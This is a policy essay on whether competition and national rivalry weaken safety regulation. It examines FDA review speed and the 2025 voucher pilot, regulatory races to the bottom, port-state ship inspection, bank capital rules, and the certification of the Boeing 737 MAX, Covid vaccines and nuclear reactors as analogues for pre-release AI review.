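KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety* reported that 71 of the 222 medicines in a 2017 study by Downing and colleagues later had safety problems. This shows how much regulators learn after approval, but it doesn't show that faster review caused the problems, because the figure includes no slower group for comparison. Downing and colleagues also found fewer problems among medicines that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. Short reviews may be safe when the evidence is clear,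 and drugs with clear evidence are also the easiest to approve quickly.

### Weighing the lives saved and lost

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that faster access to drugs under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (a life-year is one extra year of life for one person). It puts the law's harm at no more than about 56,000 life-years. By these estimates, the law did at least three times as much good as harm.

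But the first estimate was converted from money, not from a count of people who lived longer. Philipson and colleagues estimated that drug companies gained $11 billion to $13 billion and consumers gained $5 billion to $19 billion, depending on how much power a patent gives a company to set its price. They then converted the total, between $18 billion and $31 billion, into life-years at a rate that works out to $100,000 per life-year.

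A large part of the benefit is therefore company profit, which many people would not treat as equivalent to the same dollar value of better health. If we count only what consumers gained, the same rate gives 50,000 to 190,000 life-years, and the lower figure is slightly below the 56,000 lost. Leaving out profits may understate the benefit, however, because they can pay for research into new drugs. Grabowski and Wang cite estimates that a one-year delay in approval raises the cost of developing a drug by 9% to 10%.

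Olson also objects that estimates of a drug's benefits are likely to be too large if they ignore insurance. Economists often infer how much a product is worth from what people will pay for it. But insured patients pay only part of a drug's price, so they may buy a drug that is worth less to them than it costs.

The estimate of harm could be too high or too low. Philipson and colleagues base it on drugs that companies submitted in the law's first ten years and later withdrew for safety reasons, and they call it an extreme upper bound. A slower FDA would probably have approved some of those drugs anyway, so the law probably didn't cause all the harm they did. But the estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on the market, which could also do harm if reviewers rushed their review of the label.

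Olson's 2008 results allow a rough check on that missing harm. If faster review caused the whole 11% difference in deaths, reviews 10 months longer would have meant about 1,800 fewer reported deaths for the 310 drugs. If each person lost 10 years of life, that is 18,000 life-years, far below the estimated benefit. But doctors don't report every death. If they reported only one in ten, the loss would be 180,000 life-years, the same as the lower estimate of the benefit. Some of the reported deaths also had nothing to do with the drug, which would make the loss smaller. The answer therefore depends a lot on numbers that nobody knows well, including how many deaths go unreported and how many the drugs caused.

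The 1992 law probably did more good than harm, because the old reviews were very long and the law paid for more reviewers. Whether another cut of similar length would do the same is much less clear. Reviewers usually look for the most obvious dangers early, so cutting a review from two years to one may reduce safety much less than cutting it from 10 months to one or two months.

### Reviews in one or two months

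The FDA began to test such a cut in June 2025, when its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, promised a decision within one or two months to companies that received a new voucher. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities that can qualify a drug, including affordability, large unmet medical needs and moving production to the United States. The FDA says these drugs must meet the same standards for safety and effectiveness as any others.

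The review can take longer than the target suggests, because companies can submit parts of an application early and staff can start work before the official review period begins. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA launches new priority review voucher program for biopharmas*, a company could submit most of its application before finishing its clinical trial.

Even so, *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) found signs that the target weakened some reviews. The FDA normally takes 60 days to check that an application is complete. Eli Lilly asked for one week for its obesity pill, and the FDA agreed to two. One person involved said that important data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA later approved the pill.

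The programme may also have made reviewers less independent. The FDA says the usual drug centre makes the final decision, but Perrone's sources said a committee of senior officials voted on approvals and staff reviewers had no vote. Two top officials, George Tidmarsh and Sara Brenner, declined to sign off on approvals because of legal concerns. Perrone relied largely on anonymous current and former staff, who may have been among the programme's strongest critics.

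The short review target was less dangerous in some cases because the FDA was willing to miss it. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had postponed decisions on two voucher drugs because of concerns about safety and effectiveness. One was Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, which the FDA delayed by more than a month after a death it judged to be related to treatment. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, called the delays "a very good sign".

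*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than usual. The FDA had awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Makary left in May. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the agency had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. Career scientists are again managing the review times for the nine drugs still in the programme. Brenner became acting head of the FDA in December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

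It is too early to know whether the voucher drugs are less safe. The first approval came in December 2025, and in the study by Downing and colleagues, the first safety problem typically appeared more than four years after approval. The vouchers will also be hard to evaluate later, because FDA staff chose some of the early drugs for being quick to check, and the approvals include a higher dose of Wegovy, a drug many people already took. A good safety record for drugs like these would not show that the FDA can safely review a completely new drug in two months.

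### How much of this is about China?

Rivalry with China does not seem to be the main reason for the vouchers. According to BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security*, one of the original criteria treated drug manufacturing in the United States as a national security issue. But that concern is about depending on foreign factories, and a faster review mainly rewards companies for building at home. The White House also used vouchers in deals with companies that agreed to lower their prices. Fierce Biotech noted that the FDA announced the programme a day after China proposed its own reform, but the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

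American officials mention China much more openly when they talk about clinical trials. In June 2026, the health department (HHS) published *Operation Trialblazer*, a plan to speed up early trials. The department warned of "competitors that are moving faster, scaling quickly, and winning the race" for investment and talent, as quoted in Axios' *The FDA's industry-friendly about-face* (2026). *Operation Trialblazer* says that China's share of the earliest human trials passed the US share in 2021. By 2024, China had 39% of all registered trials.

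Much of the delay that officials want to remove is administrative. According to PharmTech's *Reasons to Pay Attention to Makary's Comments* (2026), Makary blamed slow contract negotiations with hospitals, repeated ethics reviews, and the FDA's own process for letting trials begin. Signing hospital contracts faster shouldn't make a drug more dangerous, but cutting the checks before its first use in humans might. That risk would fall first on trial volunteers.

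China has responded to American rules too. In *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, Bollyky (2026) told Congress that the FDA changed its rules in 2008 to let companies support American drug applications with foreign trial data, and that China then made sweeping reforms to attract trials. Those reforms included adopting international standards for drug testing. Competing for American business therefore gave China a reason to raise some standards as well as to work faster.

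## Do governments lower standards to compete for business?

People who warn of a race to the bottom expect competition for business to lower standards, though it sometimes raised them in China's drug trials. Such races do happen, but research on labour, pollution, company law and banking finds far fewer of them than companies and politicians suggest. When competition does weaken protection, the effect is usually clearer in enforcement than in written law.

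### Two conditions for a race

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour rules, environmental protection, company law, and banking and finance. They argue that a regulatory race occurs only if firms move across borders because of differences in regulation and governments set their rules to influence those moves. Across the four areas, they found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

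Either condition can fail on its own. Suppose a pollution rule costs a factory $2 million a year and moving would cost $50 million. The owner will probably stay even if the country next door has no such rule. If moving cost only $3 million, the owner might well leave, but the government might still keep the rule because voters want clean air.

Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that rules usually stay different between places because each government responds to its own politics. When rules did become more alike, it was more often because governments agreed to harmonise them or copied one another than because they were competing for business. Magnuson (2020), in *The Race to the Middle*, gives four reasons why American states copy one another: other states have already shown how a common rule works, companies like rules they know, matching rules make it easier to do business across state lines,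 and they make the federal government less likely to step in. Magnuson finds this mostly reassuring, but warns that a mediocre rule in many states can displace a better one in a few.

The survey grew out of an exchange at a 2008 conference, which Lamoreaux recalls in *Antitrust Regulation*. The congressman Barney Frank described how effectively businesses fought new rules by saying they would have to move elsewhere. Lamoreaux asked whether Congress had any way of assessing those threats, and Frank replied that Congress needed scholars' help with just this kind of question. An early version of the survey, quoted in *Laws of Attraction* (Rao, Yue and Ingram, 2011), described races as "much clearer in theory and political rhetoric than they are in reality".

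A government may relax a rule because a company threatens to leave, even if the company is bluffing. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, notes that the threat alone may be enough. Researchers who count only departures could therefore miss some of the effect of competition.

### Which firms move

Firms respond to rules when moving is cheap. Some states have "right-to-work" laws, which let employees of unionised firms refuse to join the union or pay its dues. Rao and colleagues studied Walmart's proposals for new stores in 3,179 places within 25 miles of a border between states with and without these laws. The places on the two sides were much alike, but Walmart was more likely to propose a store on the right-to-work side, and more likely to open it despite protests.

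Walmart had no unions and had faced few attempts to form one. Rao and colleagues think the company treated the law as a sign that local officials and voters would be friendly to business. Their study is good evidence that a firm may choose a location partly because of the laws there, but they did not test whether states passed those laws to attract firms.

Factories are harder to move than plans for a shop. Early studies, like the survey Radaelli quotes, found little evidence that environmental rules affect where companies invest. Konisky cites later work that found firms prefer places with weaker rules, other things being equal. The first condition is therefore more plausible for pollution than it seemed in the 1990s, at least in some industries.

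A company can easily move its legal home, because it can incorporate in a state by filing papers there while its staff stay where they are. If races to lower standards are common anywhere, they should be common in company law. The usual example is New Jersey, which began competing for incorporations in 1889 and supposedly lost its lead to Delaware early in the twentieth century.

Lamoreaux now considers the New Jersey story overstated. A few states in the Northeast abandoned their efforts to control monopolies, but others stepped theirs up, especially on the plains, where farmers had more political power and big business had less. For *The Corporate Census*, Verstein built the first database of every business formed in the United States and found that New Jersey stayed ahead of Delaware until the mid-1980s. But Pritchard points out that Delaware attracts a clear majority of the largest public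 companies. So competition over company law may matter a lot to big firms and very little to the rest.

Banks have also sought out more favorable rules. Rao and colleagues mention that American banks switched from state to federal charters in the 1860s to avoid a 10% tax on the notes that state banks issued. More recently, European banks have used cross-border mergers to shift poorly monitored risks onto the taxpayers of another country.

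### Labour standards around the world

Whether scholars believe that governments lower labour standards to compete for business depends a lot on their discipline. Willborn (2014), in *Labor Law and the Race to the Bottom*, found that about 85% of labour-law articles published since 2001 that discussed a race to the bottom accepted that it was real, most of them uncritically. In economics and political science, where researchers more often test the claim with data, 70% of the articles that mentioned it were sceptical.

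The best-known evidence for a race comes from *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), a study of 135 countries over 17 years. Davies and Vadlamannati tested whether each country's labour standards moved with a weighted average of other countries' standards, in which larger economies, for example, counted for more. The two moved together, so a cut in one country tended to go with cuts elsewhere. The link was stronger for labour practices than for labour laws, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

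Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, think that researchers have been too quick to read such results as a race to the bottom. Two countries' standards also move together when both strengthen workers' rights, and that is not such a race. They also criticise how earlier studies identified competitors. One study of exports sorted products into ten groups, so a country that sold cork and wood products counted as a competitor of one that sold iron and steel. It also ignored the volume of exports, although a smaller exporter like Cambodia probably watches China more closely than China watches it.

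Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used narrower product groups and accounted for how much each competitor exported. They measured how well countries protected union rights in practice, using one dataset of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and another of 144 from 1994 to 2010. Their main test included only cases in which competitors' protection had worsened over the previous year, because a race to lower standards should appear in those cases.

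Competing countries can influence each other, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. To deal with this, the study used how democratic the competitor countries were and whether the left or the right governed them. A change of government in Vietnam, for example, may alter how Vietnam treats its unions but is unlikely to be a response to labour policy in Bangladesh. If labour protection falls in Vietnam after such a change, and then falls in Bangladesh too, competition is a more believable reason.

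They found no race. A race would produce a clearly positive estimate, meaning that a country's protection falls when its competitors' protection falls. The estimate was 0.004 in the first dataset, with a standard error (a measure of imprecision) of 0.025, and −0.025 in the second, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither is distinguishable from zero. Dozens of variations produced similar results, except one using the ten broad product groups, which showed a weak link.

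Union rights got worse in many countries over these decades, but if Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi are right, competition for export markets was probably not the reason.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition between exporters and say their result may not apply to investment. A government might ignore a rival's exports and still be lenient with a foreign company that is deciding where to build. Whether competitors' standards were improving or worsening is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi still found no link when they added cases in which those standards had improved.

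### Stuck at the bottom

A poor country with weak standards may have little left to cut, but competition could still do harm by discouraging its government from raising them. In 1999 Gareth Porter described industrialising countries with weak pollution rules as "stuck at the bottom". Researchers on labour and the environment call this general effect regulatory chill.

The effect of competition on standards is hard to test because nobody can observe the laws a government would have passed without it. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for indirect evidence. If fear of competitors holds a government back, it should improve its standards once those competitors improve theirs. They found no sign of this. Davies and Vadlamannati's results also don't fully fit the idea, because countries with weak standards responded most to others, so they evidently could still change them.

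The kind of competitor may also matter. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren model countries that compete for the factories of multinational companies. Each country chooses stricter standards than it would without trade, because trade raises its income, and richer countries want better protection. But as more countries join in, standards get worse in a country whose competitors are very similar to it and better in one whose competitors are different. A company can easily replace one low-wage garment producer with another, so neither producer's government can demand much. This result is theoretical, but it would explain why pressure might be strongest among poor countries with similar economies.

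### Pollution enforcement in American states

American states enforce much of federal pollution law, so researchers can compare how strictly they enforce the same rules. Millimet (2014), in *Environmental Federalism*, criticizes the wider debate for relying mostly on anecdote and intuition, but several studies have tested whether states respond to one another.

The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that a state will respond when a competitor loosens its enforcement but not when the competitor tightens it. Suppose a state inspects each factory four times a year. If a competing state cuts its inspections to two, the first state would cut its own to avoid losing investment. If the competitor instead raises its inspections to six, the first state would change nothing, because it is already the more attractive place to build.

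Konisky tested this in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), using state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous-waste law from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to the states they competed with for investment, but they followed them toward stricter enforcement as well as laxer. In a race to the bottom, they would mainly follow them toward laxer enforcement. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, did find that one-sided pattern in the enforcement of surface-mining rules. Fredriksson and Millimet, in another of their studies of industry spending on pollution control, found the reverse.

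| | Do states respond to laxer competitors? | Do states respond to stricter competitors? |
|---|---|---|
| What a race to the bottom predicts | Yes | No |
| Woods, surface mining | Yes | No |
| Konisky, air, water and waste | Yes | Yes |
| Fredriksson and Millimet, spending on pollution control | No | Yes |

Some states might race while others don't, and an average would hide this. Konisky therefore checked whether competition had more effect on states with small economies, slow growth, industries that can move easily, or a lot of polluting industry. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest. In several tests, the only states that responded to competition were those that should have been least vulnerable to it.

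However, all these states were subject to federal law, which may have limited how far any of them could lower their standards. Swire, a law professor, argued in 1996 that competition between states would probably lead to serious failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards. Competing countries often have no common minimum, so a mild effect within the United States may not carry over to them.

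### Why enforcement gives way more easily

Davies and Vadlamannati's finding that competition affects labour practices more than labour laws makes political sense. A government usually needs a vote to weaken a law, and unions or environmental groups can organise against the change. But an agency can weaken enforcement by inspecting less often or accepting a promise where it used to impose a fine, and outsiders may not notice for years. The written rule stays as strict as before, as in the example of the laboratory that had to run the same four sets of tests in half the time.

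State environmental managers, who enforce the rules, also seem sensitive to how their decisions affect industry, according to a survey Konisky used in *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*. This doesn't show that they are lenient with companies, but it makes the second of Carruthers and Lamoreaux's conditions more plausible for enforcement.

Competition can affect written law too. Many American states forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these "No More Stringent" laws spread. The laws don't necessarily lower existing standards, but they stop states from raising them later.

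### Ships and the ports they visit

Shipping meets both conditions for a race. Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is mainly responsible for checking that the ship is safe. An owner can change flags with some paperwork, and several countries have offered low taxes and light requirements to attract owners. Panama and Liberia built huge registries this way during the twentieth century, mostly of foreign-owned ships. Many lax countries had signed the same safety treaties as other countries but did little to enforce them.

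In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. European governments couldn't make Liberia inspect its ships properly, but they controlled their own ports. Fourteen of them signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding in 1982, each promising to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Inspectors could hold a dangerous ship until its owner repaired it, even if the country where it was registered hadn't signed the relevant treaties.

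Ports compete as well, and a port that inspected far more strictly than its neighbours might have lost traffic to them. A common inspection target reduced that risk. The countries also shared results, so a ship that had just passed an inspection in Rotterdam was less likely to face another in Antwerp.

Port inspection then changed what owners wanted from a flag. The Paris group publishes how often it detains ships from each country, and it inspects ships under flags with bad records more often. Suppose a lax registry saves an owner $50,000 a year but leads to three extra days in detention, at $20,000 a day in lost business. The owner is then $10,000 a year worse off. Large registries therefore had a reason to improve, and Liberia and the Marshall Islands have both appeared on the group's "white list" of flags with good records.

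As with the California effect, strict countries had leverage because others wanted access to their markets. Strict countries have much less control over ships that never visit their ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers outside Europe, some under obscure or false flags. Inspectors also miss problems. The tanker *Erika* had been through several port inspections before it broke in two off Brittany in 1999. The European Union then tightened its rules.

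### London, New York and the banks

Banks can move business even more easily than shipowners can, because a trader can book a deal in London instead of New York. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officials in each city worried about losing business to the other. The law that set up Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) required it to consider the country's competitive position, and ministers promoted its light regulation as an advantage over the United States, which had tightened its accounting rules in 2002. In January 2007, a report for New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer warned that the city was losing ground to London, partly because of American regulation and lawsuits.

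The FSA later acknowledged that this competition had affected its work. After the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008, the FSA admitted in a 2011 report on the bank's failure that its supervision had been inadequate, and described sustained political pressure to keep a light touch and be mindful of London's position. However, the FSA had an interest in sharing the blame with politicians. Many supervisors at the time also believed that large banks understood their own risks better than any official could, so they might have supervised lightly even without competition from New York.

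International banking rules had also become weaker in practice while the minimum requirement stayed the same. From 1988 banks had to hold capital, which is money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8% of their assets, with safer assets counting for less. In 2004 regulators agreed to let large banks use their own models to decide how much each asset should count. If a bank's model cut the average weight of £100 of loans from 50% to 25%, the capital it needed fell from £4 to £2, although the minimum was still 8%. Regulators from the main financial centres negotiated this change together, so it shows that harmonised rules can be lax even without a race to lower standards.

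Standards rose again after 2008, partly because British and American taxpayers had to pay for bank rescues, which meant that much of the harm from weak supervision fell on the countries responsible for it. Governments also raised their standards together, which made it harder for banks to complain that foreign competitors faced looser rules. In 2010 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors negotiate common rules, raised the minimum for the most reliable kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. Parliament then abolished the FSA and did not give its successors the duty to consider Britain's competitive position.

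The 8% minimum had come from a similar bargain. In the 1980s, American banks objected to higher capital requirements because their Japanese competitors could lend more against the same capital. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard in 1987. Japan and other countries accepted a version of it the next year, partly because their banks needed access to New York and London.

The pressure to compete returned as the crisis receded. In 2023 Parliament gave Britain's financial regulators a secondary objective of supporting the country's competitiveness and growth. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the last part of the post-crisis capital rules by a year, to January 2027, citing competitiveness and uncertainty about when the United States would apply its own version.

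## Aircraft, vaccines and reactors: safety reviewers under national rivalry

Aviation, drug and nuclear regulators are closer to pre-release reviewers of AI than bank supervisors, who oversee firms that are already trading. These regulators must approve a product before anyone can use it, and all three have worked while their country's producers competed with foreign ones. Review of the Boeing 737 MAX was weak, and 346 people died. American review of Covid vaccines held up well, though the same agency made poor decisions about other treatments. The United States has loosened its rules for licensing reactors since 2025, but it is too early to know how this has affected safety.

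### Boeing's race with Airbus

In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus launched the A320neo, which it said would burn up to 15% less fuel than earlier aircraft. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft. Then the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, called Boeing to say that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided within months to put new engines on its existing 737 instead, at a cost of about $3 billion rather than $10 billion.

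The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft in March 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016.

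Some employees on Boeing's payroll worked for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, after Boeing staff had warned that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

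The FAA also relied on weak evidence about how pilots would react. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Four of the authorised employees knew about this test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, and within hours the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn that MCAS had become more powerful until after the first crash.

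Yet the review wasn't short, since Boeing submitted its proposal in January 2012, more than five years before the FAA certified the aircraft. Boeing's managers were the ones in a hurry. They kept a countdown clock in a conference room and cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics. The FAA could still have refused to certify the MAX, but that power was of little use because the agency didn't know about the danger.

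### Was foreign rivalry to blame?

Most of the pressure on the 737 MAX was commercial, although Boeing and Airbus are also national champions. Boeing feared losing customers to Airbus and would have had much the same reason to hurry if Airbus had been an American company.

Politicians did invoke national rivalry soon afterwards. In an April 2018 House debate, one speaker said that cutting red tape in certification would help American manufacturers "stay competitive" (Congressional Record, 2018). Two industry groups welcomed the resulting law as a way to secure the country's position as a global leader in aviation (SpaceNews). The law directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). These events came too late to explain a decision the FAA made in 2017, but they show rivalry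 being used to justify looser rules. Congress repealed two of the law's main provisions in December 2020, after the crashes.

American aviation agencies have delegated work to private inspectors since the 1920s, long before the A320neo, and the FAA adopted its present system in 2005. Manufacturers are meant to handle routine work while the FAA's own staff concentrate on whatever is new or critical to safety. This makes sense for an agency whose Seattle office, which mainly oversees Boeing, had only about 40 employees in 2021. But the FAA needs someone to tell it what is new, and it relied on Boeing to do that for MCAS.

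Boeing's safety problems also went beyond this contest. Current and former employees told the House committee that financial priorities had gradually displaced engineering ones after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares, several times the estimated cost of a new aircraft. In January 2013 regulators grounded Boeing's 787 after battery fires, and investigators later found inadequate FAA oversight and flawed safety assumptions in that case too. The 787 did not compete with the A320neo, so that rivalry can't have been the only cause of weak review.

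Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason for caution about how the report divides the blame. Its technical findings are better supported, because European regulators reached similar conclusions about Boeing's safety assessments.

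### A second look from Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also approved the MAX in 2017, but it relied heavily on the FAA. Its head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced European involvement in such projects, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). EASA concentrated on the features that others had pointed out as new, and its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS as new or critical. EASA's review therefore added little protection, because it started from the same information as the FAA's.

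EASA grounded the MAX in March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then insisted on examining safety-critical parts that it had not reviewed itself the first time, the German broadcaster DW reported. About 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020), and its pilots ran their own flight and simulator tests.

The new review found problems unrelated to MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the tail without a command, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. When EASA's pilots tested some combinations of failures in a simulator, the results differed from those in Boeing's documents. Boeing had also not run suitable tests of how sensor failures would affect certain high-precision approaches to airports, so EASA prohibited the MAX from flying them.

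Europe does not seem to have been hard on Boeing to help Airbus. EASA's demands concerned specific faults that other engineers could check, and it let the MAX fly again in January 2021. International competition may have helped the review, because EASA had no stake in Boeing's success and Boeing needed European customers. This is a little like the Brussels effect, with a foreign regulator's tests taking the place of a foreign rule.

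American review also slowed. The FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it (Associated Press, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). The approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). EASA had already got Boeing to promise to build a more reliable version of the sensor system into the MAX 10 and then fit it to older MAX aircraft.

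### Russia goes first with a vaccine

Russia registered its Covid vaccine on 11 August 2020, after testing it on 76 people and before starting the trial, planned for 40,000 volunteers, that was meant to show whether it worked. Officials were open about the rivalry and named the vaccine Sputnik V, after the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, ahead of the United States. A state institute developed the vaccine, a state fund promoted it and the health ministry approved it, so none of them was very independent of a government that wanted to be first.

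A trial of 76 people can miss serious dangers. If a reaction doesn't occur in any of *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, with 95% confidence. For 76 people, that is about 1 in 25. By the time of the FDA's decision on Pfizer's vaccine, researchers in the American trial had followed about 19,000 vaccinated people for a median of two months. For a group that size, the figure is about 1 in 6,000.

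Sputnik V seems to have worked, despite the risk Russia took in registering it early. Interim results in *The Lancet* in February 2021 put its efficacy at 91.6%, although outside scientists questioned the data and the World Health Organization never approved the vaccine. Early registration did little to win trust at home. In a Levada Center poll in early 2021, about six in ten Russians said they were unwilling to take the vaccine.

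### Why the FDA could wait

The FDA was also under pressure, though more from an election than from Russia. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the vote on 3 November 2020. On 6 October the FDA published guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose before seeking emergency authorisation. Harmful reactions to vaccines usually begin within about six weeks, so two months of follow-up would reveal most of the common ones. The guidance also made authorisation before the election almost impossible, and Trump called it a "political hit job".

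White House officials had held up the guidance. The FDA bypassed them by including the two-month standard in papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House then relented.

The companies supported the FDA. In September the heads of nine vaccine developers had pledged not to seek approval without evidence from large trials. They had good commercial reasons to do so, since fewer people were willing to be vaccinated. The share of Americans who said they would take a Covid vaccine had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September, according to the Pew Research Center. Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of vaccines, had also said he would resign if the agency approved one that hadn't been shown to work.

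Waiting did less harm than it would have in an ordinary drug review, because the government had paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Doses were ready to ship as soon as the FDA decided. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials produced results within months.

Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November 2020, and the agency authorised the company's Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December, the day after FDA advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour at a public meeting. Britain had authorised it nine days earlier. The *Washington Post* reported that the White House chief of staff told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise the vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed this account. If it is true, the threat saved very little time, because the advisers had already judged the evidence.

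The two-month standard could not reveal rare reactions, such as the heart inflammation that some young men developed after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, or the blood clots linked to Johnson & Johnson's. Regulators found these in 2021 by monitoring millions of vaccinated people. The FDA had accepted more uncertainty than it would for a normal approval, but it had decided how much before it saw the results.

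### The same agency gives way

The FDA had been much less careful with Covid treatments. In March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, on very little evidence. It revoked the authorisation in June, after better studies suggested that the drug didn't help and could harm the heart.

On 23 August, the day after Trump accused the FDA of delaying treatments for political reasons, the agency authorised blood plasma from people who had recovered from Covid. Hahn said plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. The figure came from a study in which 8.9% of patients given plasma rich in antibodies died within a week, compared with 13.7% of those given plasma with few antibodies. The death rate was 35% lower, but that meant about five fewer deaths per 100 patients. The study also had no group that went without plasma. Hahn apologised for the mistake.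 A large British trial later found that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

The FDA made its plasma and vaccine decisions under the same commissioner and president, and with many of the same staff. But for plasma, it didn't wait for the results of large randomised trials already under way, had published no threshold that a treatment had to pass, and held no public meeting of advisers before the decision. There was also no group of worried companies asking it to be strict. Since emergency authorisation requires only that a product may be effective, officials had a lot of room to give way to pressure.

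Foreign rivalry had little to do with either mistake. If anything, Russia's example may have made it easier to wait. On the day Russia registered Sputnik V, the American health secretary, Alex Azar, said the point was to have a safe and effective vaccine, not to be first.

### Eighteen months to license a reactor

President Trump explicitly cited foreign rivalry when he ordered changes to nuclear safety review on 23 May 2025. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), says nuclear energy can free the United States from "dependence on geopolitical rivals" and supply energy-intensive industries such as AI. It accuses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of guarding against remote risks without considering the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs" of doing so. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform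 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) also gives less dependence on foreign technology as a reason for the reform.

The order affects all five dimensions of rigor:

- **Time:** The NRC must decide within 18 months on an application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on one to keep an existing reactor going. The clock stops only if the applicant is at fault.
- **Range:** If the defence or energy department has already tested a design and shown it to be safe, the NRC may look only at risks from new uses.
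- **Evidence:** The NRC must reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and focus on "credible, realistic risks".
- **Independence:** The White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, set up to cut federal spending, take part in rewriting the rules. An expert committee on reactor safety shrinks to the legal minimum.
- **Power to delay:** The NRC can still refuse a licence, but caps on the fees it charges by the hour enforce the deadlines.

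The fee caps could greatly affect safety reviews. If a cap covers 30,000 hours of staff time and reviewers find a fault that needs another 5,000, the NRC must fund those hours from elsewhere, decide without the extra work, or refuse the licence. The 1992 drug law also tied money to deadlines, but it paid for many more reviewers. This order calls for staff cuts, although it lets the teams that license new reactors grow.

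Supporters of faster licensing have a reasonable complaint. Since 1978 the NRC has authorised far fewer reactors than its predecessors did, and only two of them have entered commercial operation. Delaying a reactor can do hidden harm, as delaying a drug can, because fossil fuels kill people through air pollution. But the NRC licensed about a dozen other reactors that companies abandoned or never started, mainly because of cost, and faster licensing would not have rescued those projects.

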